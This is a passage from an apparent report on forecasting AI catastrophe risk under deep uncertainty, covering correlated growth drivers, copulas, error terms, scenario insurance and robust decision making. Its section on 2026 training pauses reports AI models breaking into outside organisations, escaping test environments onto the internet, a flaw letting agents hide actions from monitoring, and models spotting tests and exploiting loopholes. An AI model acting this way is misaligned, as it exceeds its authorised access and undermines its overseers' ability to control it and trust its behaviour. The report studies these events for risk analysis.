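This result depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models shows efficiency rising about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but no rise when measured against ordinary transformers. Developers already use transformers, so a forecast that starts from today's models includes the transformer's advantage in the effect of compute. Adding it again as algorithmic progress would count it twice. The link between compute and algorithmic progress will persist only if researchers keep finding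 methods that gain from scale. A shortage of compute could make that harder too, because such methods may look unimpressive in small experiments.

### Revenue and investors

More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and it spent 58 cents of every dollar on computing and infrastructure. If its next models disappointed customers, it would have less to spend on compute for later ones.

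So far, however, AI companies' budgets have depended more on investors than on customers, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. In March 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that OpenAI had just raised $110 billion and Anthropic $30 billion. He estimated that these sums would cover each company's compute for the year, even without any revenue. Compute growth therefore depends on investors' expectations of what AI will become, which can change much faster than the technology.

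Long contracts delay the effect of revenue on compute. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and expects to incur about half by the end of 2030. A fall in revenue might barely change its compute next year but greatly reduce its orders for 2030. A correlation estimated from one year to the next could miss most of this effect.

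### One forecast, several causes

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that the forecast fell 28 percent for 2028, to $758 billion, and 40 percent for 2030, to $923 billion. Spending would now grow about 10 percent a year between 2028 and 2030, instead of about 21 percent.

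SemiAnalysis attributed the cut mainly to slower growth in the leading AI companies' recurring revenue and to a shortage of debt and equity financing. It gave less weight to a delay to 5.8 gigawatts of American data centres. The firm sells its *Accelerator & HBM Model* to institutional clients, so outsiders cannot easily check how much each cause contributed. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum questioned whether these causes justified such a large cut, since SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity for SpaceX ten days earlier.

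Each kind of shock links the drivers differently. A construction delay leaves a company with fewer chips but the same budget for researchers. Weak revenue or cautious lenders can reduce spending on both, and Whitfill and colleagues consider it plausible that growth in compute and research staff would slow together. Analysts disagree about which kind of shock is more likely. In July, IEEE ComSoc quoted Alex Cordovil of the market research firm Dell'Oro as saying that demand was no longer in question and the risk was now in delivery. Four months later, SemiAnalysis gave more weight to revenue and financing.

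Changes in spending and chip prices can also partly offset each other. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*, reports that SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2030 power demand by 34 percent, slightly less than it cut its spending forecast. SemiAnalysis also expects competition to force Nvidia to accept lower margins. If chips become cheaper when demand weakens, a 40 percent cut in spending removes less than 40 percent of the compute.

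Suppose the largest training run at the end of the four-year example is 40 percent smaller than in the central cell, a loss of 0.22 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress is unaffected, the risk falls from 8.7 to 7.0 percent. If algorithmic progress also slows by the amount Whitfill and colleagues' rule implies, the risk falls to 5.7 percent, a reduction nearly twice as large.

Near-term forecasts have been much steadier. 莊 reports in *AI數據中心泡沫破裂？* that, as of June, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of the hyperscalers' own North American data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent in six months. Companies were already building most of that capacity, but much of the capacity for 2030 still depends on financing. Shared shocks are therefore likely to matter more in a four-year analysis than in a one-year one.

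### Research labour in place of compute

A company that cannot get more chips might hire more researchers, choose its experiments more carefully, or use AI systems to design them. If this works well, algorithmic progress can continue while compute growth slows. How well it works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, *σ*, which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. The two are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can achieve.

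In a standard formula from economics, research effort *F* depends on research compute *K* and labour *L*:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\gamma)L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *γ* is the weight on compute. Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. Research effort rises 4.6-fold if *σ* is 2.58 but only 1.8-fold if *σ* is 0.5. With *σ* at 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

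Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of *σ* = 2.58, meaning compute and labour are strong substitutes.

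A second version of the model accounts for realistic experiments needing more compute as frontier models grow, so progress may depend on how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. Changing this one assumption and using the same data gave a *σ* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A *σ* of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

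Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no separate historical data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. In one of their checks it falls to 0.89, just below 1, which would make the inputs complements, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

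Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would provide much better evidence. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

AI systems could supply far more labour than hiring can, but they also need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. They also estimate whether AI helps research enough to keep progress accelerating if compute and human staff stay fixed. This would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point raises it by 9 percent, though they think this effect has been growing.

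On these figures, algorithmic progress still depends on growth in compute and staff. Even a high *σ* would only weaken the positive correlation between the drivers. The correlation would be negative only if algorithms improved faster when compute was scarce, for example because companies moved their best people from building larger models to making models efficient. None of these estimates shows that this has happened.

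### What correlation does to risk

In the invented example, the yearly growth of compute has a standard deviation of 0.15 orders of magnitude and that of algorithms 0.20. If *ρ* is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of total growth over four years is

$$4\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.20^2 + 2\rho \times 0.15 \times 0.20}$$

The last term is zero when the drivers are independent. The table compares that case with correlations of 0.6 and −0.6, which are also invented. It assumes the two growth rates are jointly normal.

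| | *ρ* = −0.6 | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of growth (orders of magnitude) | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.26 |
| Risk, 5th percentile | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Risk, median | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Risk, average | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Risk, 95th percentile | 23% | 38% | 51% |
| Chance that risk exceeds 50% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 5.3% |

Each driver's distribution and the median risk are the same in all three columns, but the extremes differ. Assuming the drivers are independent when their true correlation is 0.6 would understate the chance of a risk above 50 percent by more than half. A reader who saw only the median and a separate chart for each driver would not notice the error.

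A positive correlation widens the results here because the drivers' growth rates add up in logarithms, but it narrows results that depend on a ratio. The efficiency condition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares the growth of efficiency with the growth of research staff, and the paper draws the two independently. They may well be positively correlated, since more staff should produce faster efficiency gains. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.6 would narrow the spread of the logarithm of their ratio by about a quarter. The share of draws that meet the condition would rise only from 56 to 58 percent.

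Correlation also makes Sobol indices harder to interpret. With a correlation of 0.6, learning the growth of compute would remove 74 percent of the variance in effective compute, up from 36 percent with independence, because it would also provide information about the growth of algorithms. Learning the growth of algorithms would remove 85 percent. The two figures add up to 159 percent, so they can no longer be read as each driver's share of the uncertainty.

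### Why past data cannot settle the correlation

Compute and algorithmic efficiency have both risen for more than a decade, so their levels are almost perfectly correlated. That is true of any two quantities that grow steadily, whether or not one affects the other. To find a link, an analyst has to check whether algorithms improved faster than usual in years when compute grew faster than usual. If both growth rates had been constant, there would be no such years, and the analyst could not estimate the correlation between them.

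The actual growth rates of compute and algorithmic progress vary somewhat, but there are too few observations to estimate their correlation precisely. If ten yearly pairs show a correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89. Narrowing the interval to within 0.1 on either side of the estimate would take around 160 years of data. Quarterly figures would provide more observations, but several of them may reflect the same training run or investment boom. AI companies' methods have also changed, so a correlation from the 2010s might not apply to the 2030s.

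Errors in estimating training compute add a false negative correlation between compute and algorithmic quality, which could hide a positive one. Ho and colleagues calculate algorithmic quality by subtracting the contribution of training compute from a model's measured capability, so overestimating a model's compute leads to an underestimate of its algorithmic quality. These errors have probably become more common as companies publish less about their training runs.

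One way to avoid the problem is to extrapolate capability directly, because its past trend already includes any links between the drivers. Ho and colleagues used this method to project a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. But they note that the method does not account for what drives the trend. It therefore cannot show what would happen if compute growth slowed, which governments often want to know.

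### Four ways to handle dependence

The most informative remedy is to model what makes the drivers move together. An analyst could let investors' confidence determine how much is spent on chips and researchers, and let those two inputs determine algorithmic progress. The model then produces the correlation itself. This requires an equation and parameters for every link, including the disputed *σ*, but it is the only one of the four remedies that can show what a policy would do.

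Suppose that a government limits compute growth to 2× a year, and that algorithms would otherwise improve 3× a year. Under the example's risk function, the result depends on why the drivers are correlated:

| Link between the drivers | Algorithmic progress under the limit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compute drives algorithms (*ρ* = 0.6) | 2.2× a year | 2.5% |
| Investors' money drives both, and the limit leaves research budgets alone (*ρ* = 0.6) | 3× a year | 4.4% |
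| Scarce compute makes companies work harder on algorithms (*ρ* = −0.6) | 4.1× a year | 7.6% |

The first two rows have the same correlation but different risks, so an analyst who knew the correlation exactly could still misjudge the policy.

If the aim is only to describe uncertainty, a copula may be enough. This is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. In the most common version, the computer draws two correlated values from a standard normal distribution, converts each to a percentile, and looks up those percentiles in the distributions of the two drivers. For example, it might first draw independent values of 1.0 for compute and 0.5 for algorithms. To give them a correlation of 0.6, it replaces the second with 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. Both drivers are then at their 84th percentile, with compute growing 4.2× a year and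 algorithms improving 4.8×. Without the correlation, algorithms would have improved 3.8×.

The analyst has to choose a type of copula as well as a correlation, and the type matters most in the extremes. With a normal copula and a correlation of 0.6, if compute growth is in its top tenth, algorithmic progress has a 39 percent chance of being in its own top tenth. The chance drops to 19 percent for the top hundredth and keeps falling towards zero further out. With a t copula that has the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, the chance levels off at about 31 percent. Both copulas are symmetric, so neither suits drivers that are loosely linked in normal times but fall together in a crash. Adding the crash as a separate scenario with its own probability is simpler and easier for readers to question.

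An analyst who does not trust any estimate of the dependence can calculate bounds that hold for any dependence. In the example, compute growth has a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding 5.9× a year, and algorithmic progress has a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding 7.4×. Effective compute can grow faster than the product of these limits, about 44× a year, only if at least one driver exceeds its limit, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent however the drivers are related. The 95th percentile of risk is therefore at most 76 percent, the risk at 44× a year. A slightly better choice of limits lowers this bound to 75 percent, and a similar argument gives a lower bound of 9 percent.

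The upper bound is higher than the 60 percent that perfect correlation would give. With perfect correlation, the fastest compute growth always comes with the fastest algorithmic progress, so some of the worst 5 percent of outcomes are far more extreme than they need to be to exceed the 95th percentile. Pairing the fastest growth in one driver with fast but less extreme growth in the other makes the mildest of those outcomes worse, which raises the 95th percentile. This pairing is unlikely in practice, and a range from 9 to 75 percent is too wide for most decisions. The bounds are still useful for testing a conclusion, because one that holds at both ends does not depend on the correlation. Both bounds assume that each driver's own distribution is right.

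In a grid without probabilities, the analyst can only remove combinations that she considers impossible, as in the consistency checks used to build scenarios. She might remove the cell with slow compute growth and fast algorithmic progress (*c* = 2, *a* = 6) and the cell with fast compute growth and slow algorithmic progress (*c* = 5, *a* = 1.5). If readers then give the seven remaining cells equal weight, the levels of the two drivers have a correlation of 0.5, and the average risk rises from 15 to 16.5 percent.

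Striking out a cell also treats an unlikely combination as impossible. Whitfill and colleagues' rule would exclude slow compute growth with fast algorithmic progress, which could occur if labour can replace compute. The evidence on whether it can is weak, so keeping the cell and marking it as unlikely would be safer.

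## Drivers the methods leave out

A correlation can only link drivers that are already in a model, and the nine-cell example has just two. Better data on compute and algorithms would not help if the model leaves out a known driver for simplicity, connects the right drivers with the wrong equations, or omits a driver nobody has thought of.

Any of these omissions could change the results a great deal. Suppose an omitted driver could multiply or divide the hazard by 3 (an invented figure). The risk in the central cell would then rise from 8.7 percent to about 24 percent, or fall to about 3 percent. Tripling the hazard raises the risk almost as much as doubling algorithmic progress from 3× to 6× a year, which gives 26 percent. In the fastest cell, the risk would rise from 52 percent to 89 percent, or fall to 22 percent.

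### Known drivers left out for simplicity

Developers use compute to run models as well as to train them. Bengio and colleagues describe large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science from letting models use more compute to work through intermediate steps before answering. Two companies with the same training compute and equally good algorithms can therefore have systems of different ability. More compute also lets more copies of a model work at once. In the formula that Murray and colleagues use for cyberattacks, ten times as many copies could mean up to ten times as many attempts per attacker, with no change in *c* or *a*.

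Data can raise or lower risk. Bengio and colleagues list a data shortage as one reason progress might slow or stop before 2030. The kind of data also matters, since a model trained on a lot of computer code and little biology is more useful for hacking than for making a biological virus. The example's risk function treats every tenfold gain in effective compute as equally dangerous, whatever the training data.

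The harm a model can do also depends on how many people use it and how much they let it do alone. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten does. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, argues that harm can grow faster than use when organisations rely on AI for hard decisions. Mistakes in such decisions are difficult to detect, so people overtrust the systems, check them less and use them more. If use doubled and the share of mistakes that go uncaught also doubled, the harm would quadruple. Pilditch does not measure how strong this mechanism is.

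Security determines who controls a model. Someone who steals its weights, the internal numbers that training produces, gets its abilities without paying for any training compute. Theft can therefore make a world where the largest training runs grow slowly as dangerous as one where they grow fast. Security also covers containment, which means keeping a model inside the environment its developer put it in.

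Safety research should lower the hazard at a given level of capability, although nobody has measured how productive it is. It also has to adapt as models change. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Finally, governments and companies respond to what they see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, calculating risk from growth rates alone amounts to assuming that nobody reacts to growing danger.

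### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In response, both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic had earlier said that it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

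Another incident stopped more of OpenAI's work in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. After repairs, the company resumed training on October 1, ending an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

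OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. The delay was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

Anthropic's pauses had more than one cause. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises the company's stock-market filing, which described four models that escaped their test environments and got into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. A mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. The company suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning. Separately, it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the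 model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted this delay.

The pre-training delay is therefore better evidence that companies respond to expected danger than that they respond to incidents. The same is true of Anthropic's new rule to wait 14 days before using an advanced model to help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

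A grid of fixed growth rates leaves out the effect of AI incidents on growth. If more capable AI causes more incidents, and incidents lead to pauses, then growth should lose more time in fast scenarios than in slow ones. In a hypothetical case, pauses might stop all growth in effective compute for six weeks a year in the central scenario, three months a year in the fastest, and not at all in the slowest.

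| Cell | Risk without pauses | Risk with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest (*c* = 2, *a* = 1.5) | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Central (*c* = 3, *a* = 3) | 8.7% | 5.7% |
| Fastest (*c* = 5, *a* = 6) | 52% | 15% |

The range across the three cells shrinks by about three quarters. A model without this feedback could therefore exaggerate the danger of fast growth.

The real pauses were much weaker than these. OpenAI's September pause lasted 3 percent of the year, and each pause applied to one company while others kept working. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay therefore hurts the company, but its rivals can soon make up the lost progress. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

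Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pre-training starts. It accepts that the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that new products came out on September 22 and November 9. Analysts estimating how much incidents slow growth thus have very few cases, and most of the dates come from the companies.

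Pauses can also lower the hazard without slowing growth for long. Anthropic said that its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and OpenAI cut its models off from the internet before it resumed training. It is hard to judge how much these steps improved safety. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

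### The wrong equations

A model can include compute and algorithms and still connect them wrongly. The nine-cell example keeps algorithmic progress constant for four years, but recent evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

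On a benchmark scale like that of Ho and colleagues, scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. In the example's central cell, effective compute grows 9× a year. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, it would have to grow 9^1.9, or 65×, a year. If training compute still grows threefold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 22× a year, far above the grid's highest value of 6.

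According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In the example, even 1.4 would require algorithms to improve about 7× a year, but 1.1 would require less than 4×. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

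Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Research feedback can be overestimated too. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A forecast that assumed progress sped up by the same factor would have predicted about six times the roughly twofold acceleration METR measured. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may overrate their own productivity. But even if it is accurate, progress could still have only doubled in pace if research also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up, such as the supply of computing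 power for experiments.

### How wrong past forecasts have been

Past errors give some idea of how wide an analyst's ranges should be. In one of the clearest, Whitfill and colleagues and the OECD both projected time horizons from a trend of doubling every seven months, but since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four months. Over two years, horizons grow 11-fold if they double every seven months and 64-fold if they double every four, so the old trend gives a result that is too low by a factor of about six. Part of the gap may come from changes in METR's tasks rather than in the models.

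The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised specialists. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration that METR found, it is speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7.

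Other forecasts have overestimated AI's progress or its effects. The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, and found that events had unfolded more slowly than in the scenario. In the laboratory trial described by Parry and colleagues, novices with access to AI did far worse than the median forecaster had expected.

The same forecast can be too fast in some respects and too slow in others. *AI 2027* had earlier proved too fast overall, but in thezvi's reading, the speed-up at Anthropic is several months ahead of the one in the scenario. An analyst who had delayed every date by the same amount after the first grading would have made the date for this speed-up less accurate.

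These cases are too few and too closely related to give a reliable error rate. For example, the faster horizon trend and the speed-up at Anthropic may be partly the same event. People also tend to remember surprising errors better than forecasts that were roughly right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the companies whose progress is being forecast systematically compare influential models with outcomes.

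Still, the cases allow a simple test of the earlier simulation, which treated the drivers as independent. A doubling time of four months instead of seven means that the exponential growth rate was 1.75 times what was expected. If growth in effective compute could be off by the same factor in either direction, the central cell's risk would range from 1.8 to 80 percent. The simulation's 5th and 95th percentiles were 1.7 and 38 percent, so its lower end nearly matches this range, but its upper end looks too low.

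### Rival models and error terms

An analyst who is unsure of a model's structure can run several models on the same inputs. The three versions of the example's risk function, for instance, give risks from 32 percent to almost 100 percent in the fastest cell. Their average, 61 percent, matches none of the three results and would change if the analyst added a fourth version. Reporting the results separately is more useful because it shows that the answer depends on how steeply the hazard rises.

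An analyst who ran several capability models would have had some warning of the speed-up at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out research feedback, but the AI Futures Project's and METR's models include it, so running all three would have shown that a faster pace was possible without faster compute growth. None of them includes an incident that makes a company stop training, so comparing their results would not have suggested the pauses.

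An explicit error term is a simpler remedy. The analyst adds a random quantity *u* to the logarithm of the hazard, so that the example's risk function becomes

$$\ln H = \ln 0.002 + x + u$$

where *x* is still the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude. Suppose *u* follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and she believes that omitted factors change the hazard by less than a factor of 3 in either direction 90 percent of the time. The standard deviation of *u* is then ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67. Added to the simulation with independent drivers, the error term has these effects:

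| Omitted factors, 90% range | Risk, 5th percentile | Risk, median | Risk, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 8.7% | 38% |
| Factor of 3 either way | 1.3% | 8.7% | 48% |
| Factor of 10 either way | 0.5% | 8.7% | 79% |

With a factor of 3, the error term accounts for 31 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the hazard, compared with 25 percent for compute growth. The analyst would be less sure about what she had left out than about how fast compute will grow. The past errors in pace suggested an upper end of about 80 percent, which would require a factor of 10. Some of those errors concern growth rates, which the simulation already varies, so using them to set the error term would count part of the uncertainty twice.

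An error term with a mean of zero also assumes that the model's estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If the analyst expects companies to respond to incidents by slowing down, she should give *u* a mean below zero in the fast scenarios. Eli Lifland made an informal correction of this kind when he moved the AI Futures Project's dates later. The error term shows how much could be missing from the model, but not what. A government can't tell from a wider range whether to spend money on protecting model weights, on monitoring or on hospitals.

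### Surprising scenarios and insurance

An analyst can look for omitted causes by building deliberately surprising scenarios, starting with a result her model treats as unlikely and asking what could cause it. For example, the slowest cell has a risk of 1.3 percent. Its hazard would have to be about 20 times as high to match the 24 percent risk of the central cell with a tripled hazard. Three omitted factors that each multiplied the hazard by 2.7 would be enough. They might be the theft of a leading model, very cheap computing power for running copies of it, and companies giving it wide access to their systems. Each is conceivable even if training compute only doubles every year.

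Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for hard cases partly because the resulting tools often work well in easier ones too. They also want economists, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to take part in AI forecasting because it relies on a narrow set of methods. But scenario writers also have to be willing to include the possibilities they think of. The Government Office for Science considered very capable AI that few people use, but left it out of its scenarios.

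Surprising scenarios still lack probabilities and estimates of damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to produce both. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team would write detailed stories about possible AI catastrophes, each of which moves an event from the third group to the second. Insurance underwriters, who estimate rare losses for a living, would then estimate how likely each event was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would repeat.

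American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. Under a federal programme, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the size of the explosion and the direction of the wind. No such attack had occurred, but insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered in the affected area.

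Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which the total loss up to time *t* is

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here *N(t)* is the random number of events and *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*th event. In the simplest version of the model, events occur at a constant average rate and the losses are independent of one another. The expected loss per year is then the yearly rate multiplied by the average loss, and an analyst can add up the results for different kinds of event.

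In an invented example, the underwriters consider two scenarios. One has a yearly rate of 0.02 and would cost $50 billion, and the other has a yearly rate of 0.005 and would cost $400 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion plus $2 billion, or $3 billion a year. The underwriters then add a third scenario, with a yearly rate of 0.001 and a cost of $5 trillion. The chance of at least one event in four years barely changes, from 9.5 to 9.9 percent, but the expected loss rises to $8 billion a year, $5 billion of which comes from the scenario missing from the first estimate.

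Carpenter and colleagues argue that, under reasonable assumptions about its costs, the process works better than relying only on past events. They also expect it to limit excessive pessimism, because someone has to turn a frightening idea into a specific chain of events before anyone gives it a probability. They want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. That seems wise, since people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one, even though adding details cannot make it more likely.

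The proposal is weakest where the underwriters supply the numbers. For the bomb in Atlanta, they have records of property and wages, and physicists can estimate how far the caesium would spread. For an AI system that copies itself to thousands of computers, they would have little more than expert judgement, which the models of Murray and colleagues already depend on. The method might still have helped before the incidents of 2026. The idea of AI systems breaking out of test environments was not new, and a detailed story about one might have led analysts to ask what the company would do next and how long it would stop training.

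Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process cannot eliminate deep ambiguity. If nobody has identified a driver, no team can write a scenario about it, and rival models will all omit it. An error term can allow for its effects, but only by assuming how large future surprises will be. None of these methods can show whether the driver would raise or lower the risk, or which policy would counter it.

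The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If some unknown kind of event has a constant yearly rate and has not happened in *T* years, the record rules out only rates above about 3/*T*, at 95 percent confidence. Six years of frontier language models without such an event would be compatible with a rate as high as 0.5 a year, which means a 39 percent chance of at least one event each year. The true rate may be far lower, and it may change as AI systems become more capable.

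## Comparing policies across the whole range

A government can sometimes choose well without knowing how large a risk is. If the same policy is best whether the risk is 20 percent or 80 percent, officials only need to know whether the risk is high enough to make that policy worthwhile.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in the nine-cell example a precaution halves the risk of catastrophe but causes a loss of 5, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100. If *P* is the risk without the precaution, the expected loss is 100*P* for waiting and 5 + 50*P* for acting, so the precaution is worth taking when *P* is above 10 percent.

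That happens when *c* × *a* is above about 9.8 a year, which is true in four of the nine cells. The same four cells are above 10 percent in all three earlier versions of the risk function, so the analyst doesn't have to settle which version is right for this decision. An omitted driver could matter more. The precaution would be worthwhile in seven cells if the driver tripled the hazard, but only in the fastest cell if it cut the hazard to a third.

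### Robust decision making

Conventional decision analysis starts with agreed probabilities and looks for the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision making, which researchers mostly at RAND developed for problems of deep uncertainty, starts with the policies and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. Researchers have applied it to greenhouse gas emissions and water supply, among other problems. The analyst works in a loop:

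1. She lists candidate policies and defines what counts as failure.
2. She runs a model of each policy across many combinations of the drivers.
3. She searches the runs for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. She revises the policies to deal with those failures, chooses warning signs that would trigger a change of course, and runs the model again.

In the example, a policy counts as failing in any cell where the alternative has a lower expected cost. Waiting fails in the four riskiest cells, and acting fails in the other five. A revised policy might wait a year, measure the growth of effective compute, and adopt the precaution only if growth exceeded 9.8-fold. This policy has the same expected cost as waiting in the five safer cells. If the delay weakens the precaution so that it cuts the risk by 45 percent instead of 50, the revised policy's expected cost in the fastest cell is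 2.6 higher than that of acting at once.

This depends on reading the warning sign correctly. A planner who mistook the fastest cell for a slow one would do 21 worse than if they had acted at once. Such a mistake is possible because researchers can't measure even past algorithmic progress precisely. A misreading close to the boundary would do much less harm, since acting and waiting have similar expected costs there.

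Two recent papers recommend the method for AI policy. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that policies built on contested forecasts tend to end either in gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or in plans that fail when the assumptions turn out wrong. It proposes testing strategies against hundreds of plausible futures instead. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) addresses the problem that a broad set of scenarios will suggest far more preparations than a government can afford. It recommends prioritizing preparations that are useful in many futures or that protect cheaply against the most severe ones, and reviewing the list whenever conditions cross a signpost agreed in advance. The precaution in the example qualifies mainly as cheap protection, since it has a net benefit in fewer than half of the cells but saves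 a net 21 in the worst one.

### Describing the failures

With nine cells, it is easy to see where waiting fails. A real study may have thousands of runs and a dozen drivers, so analysts must describe the failures in terms officials can remember. Scenario discovery is a computer search for such a description, usually a box defined by limits on a few drivers, such as "algorithmic efficiency grows more than 3× a year".

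A common algorithm begins with a box around all the runs. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the runs that remain. The result is a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst picks one by weighing two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all failures}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{failures inside the box}}{\text{all runs inside the box}}$$

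A box with low coverage misses many failures, and one with low density produces many false alarms. Trimming a box usually increases density but reduces coverage. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions because these are easier to understand.

Suppose the analyst draws many values of *c* between 2 and 5 and of *a* between 1.5 and 6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Waiting fails in 48 percent of the runs.

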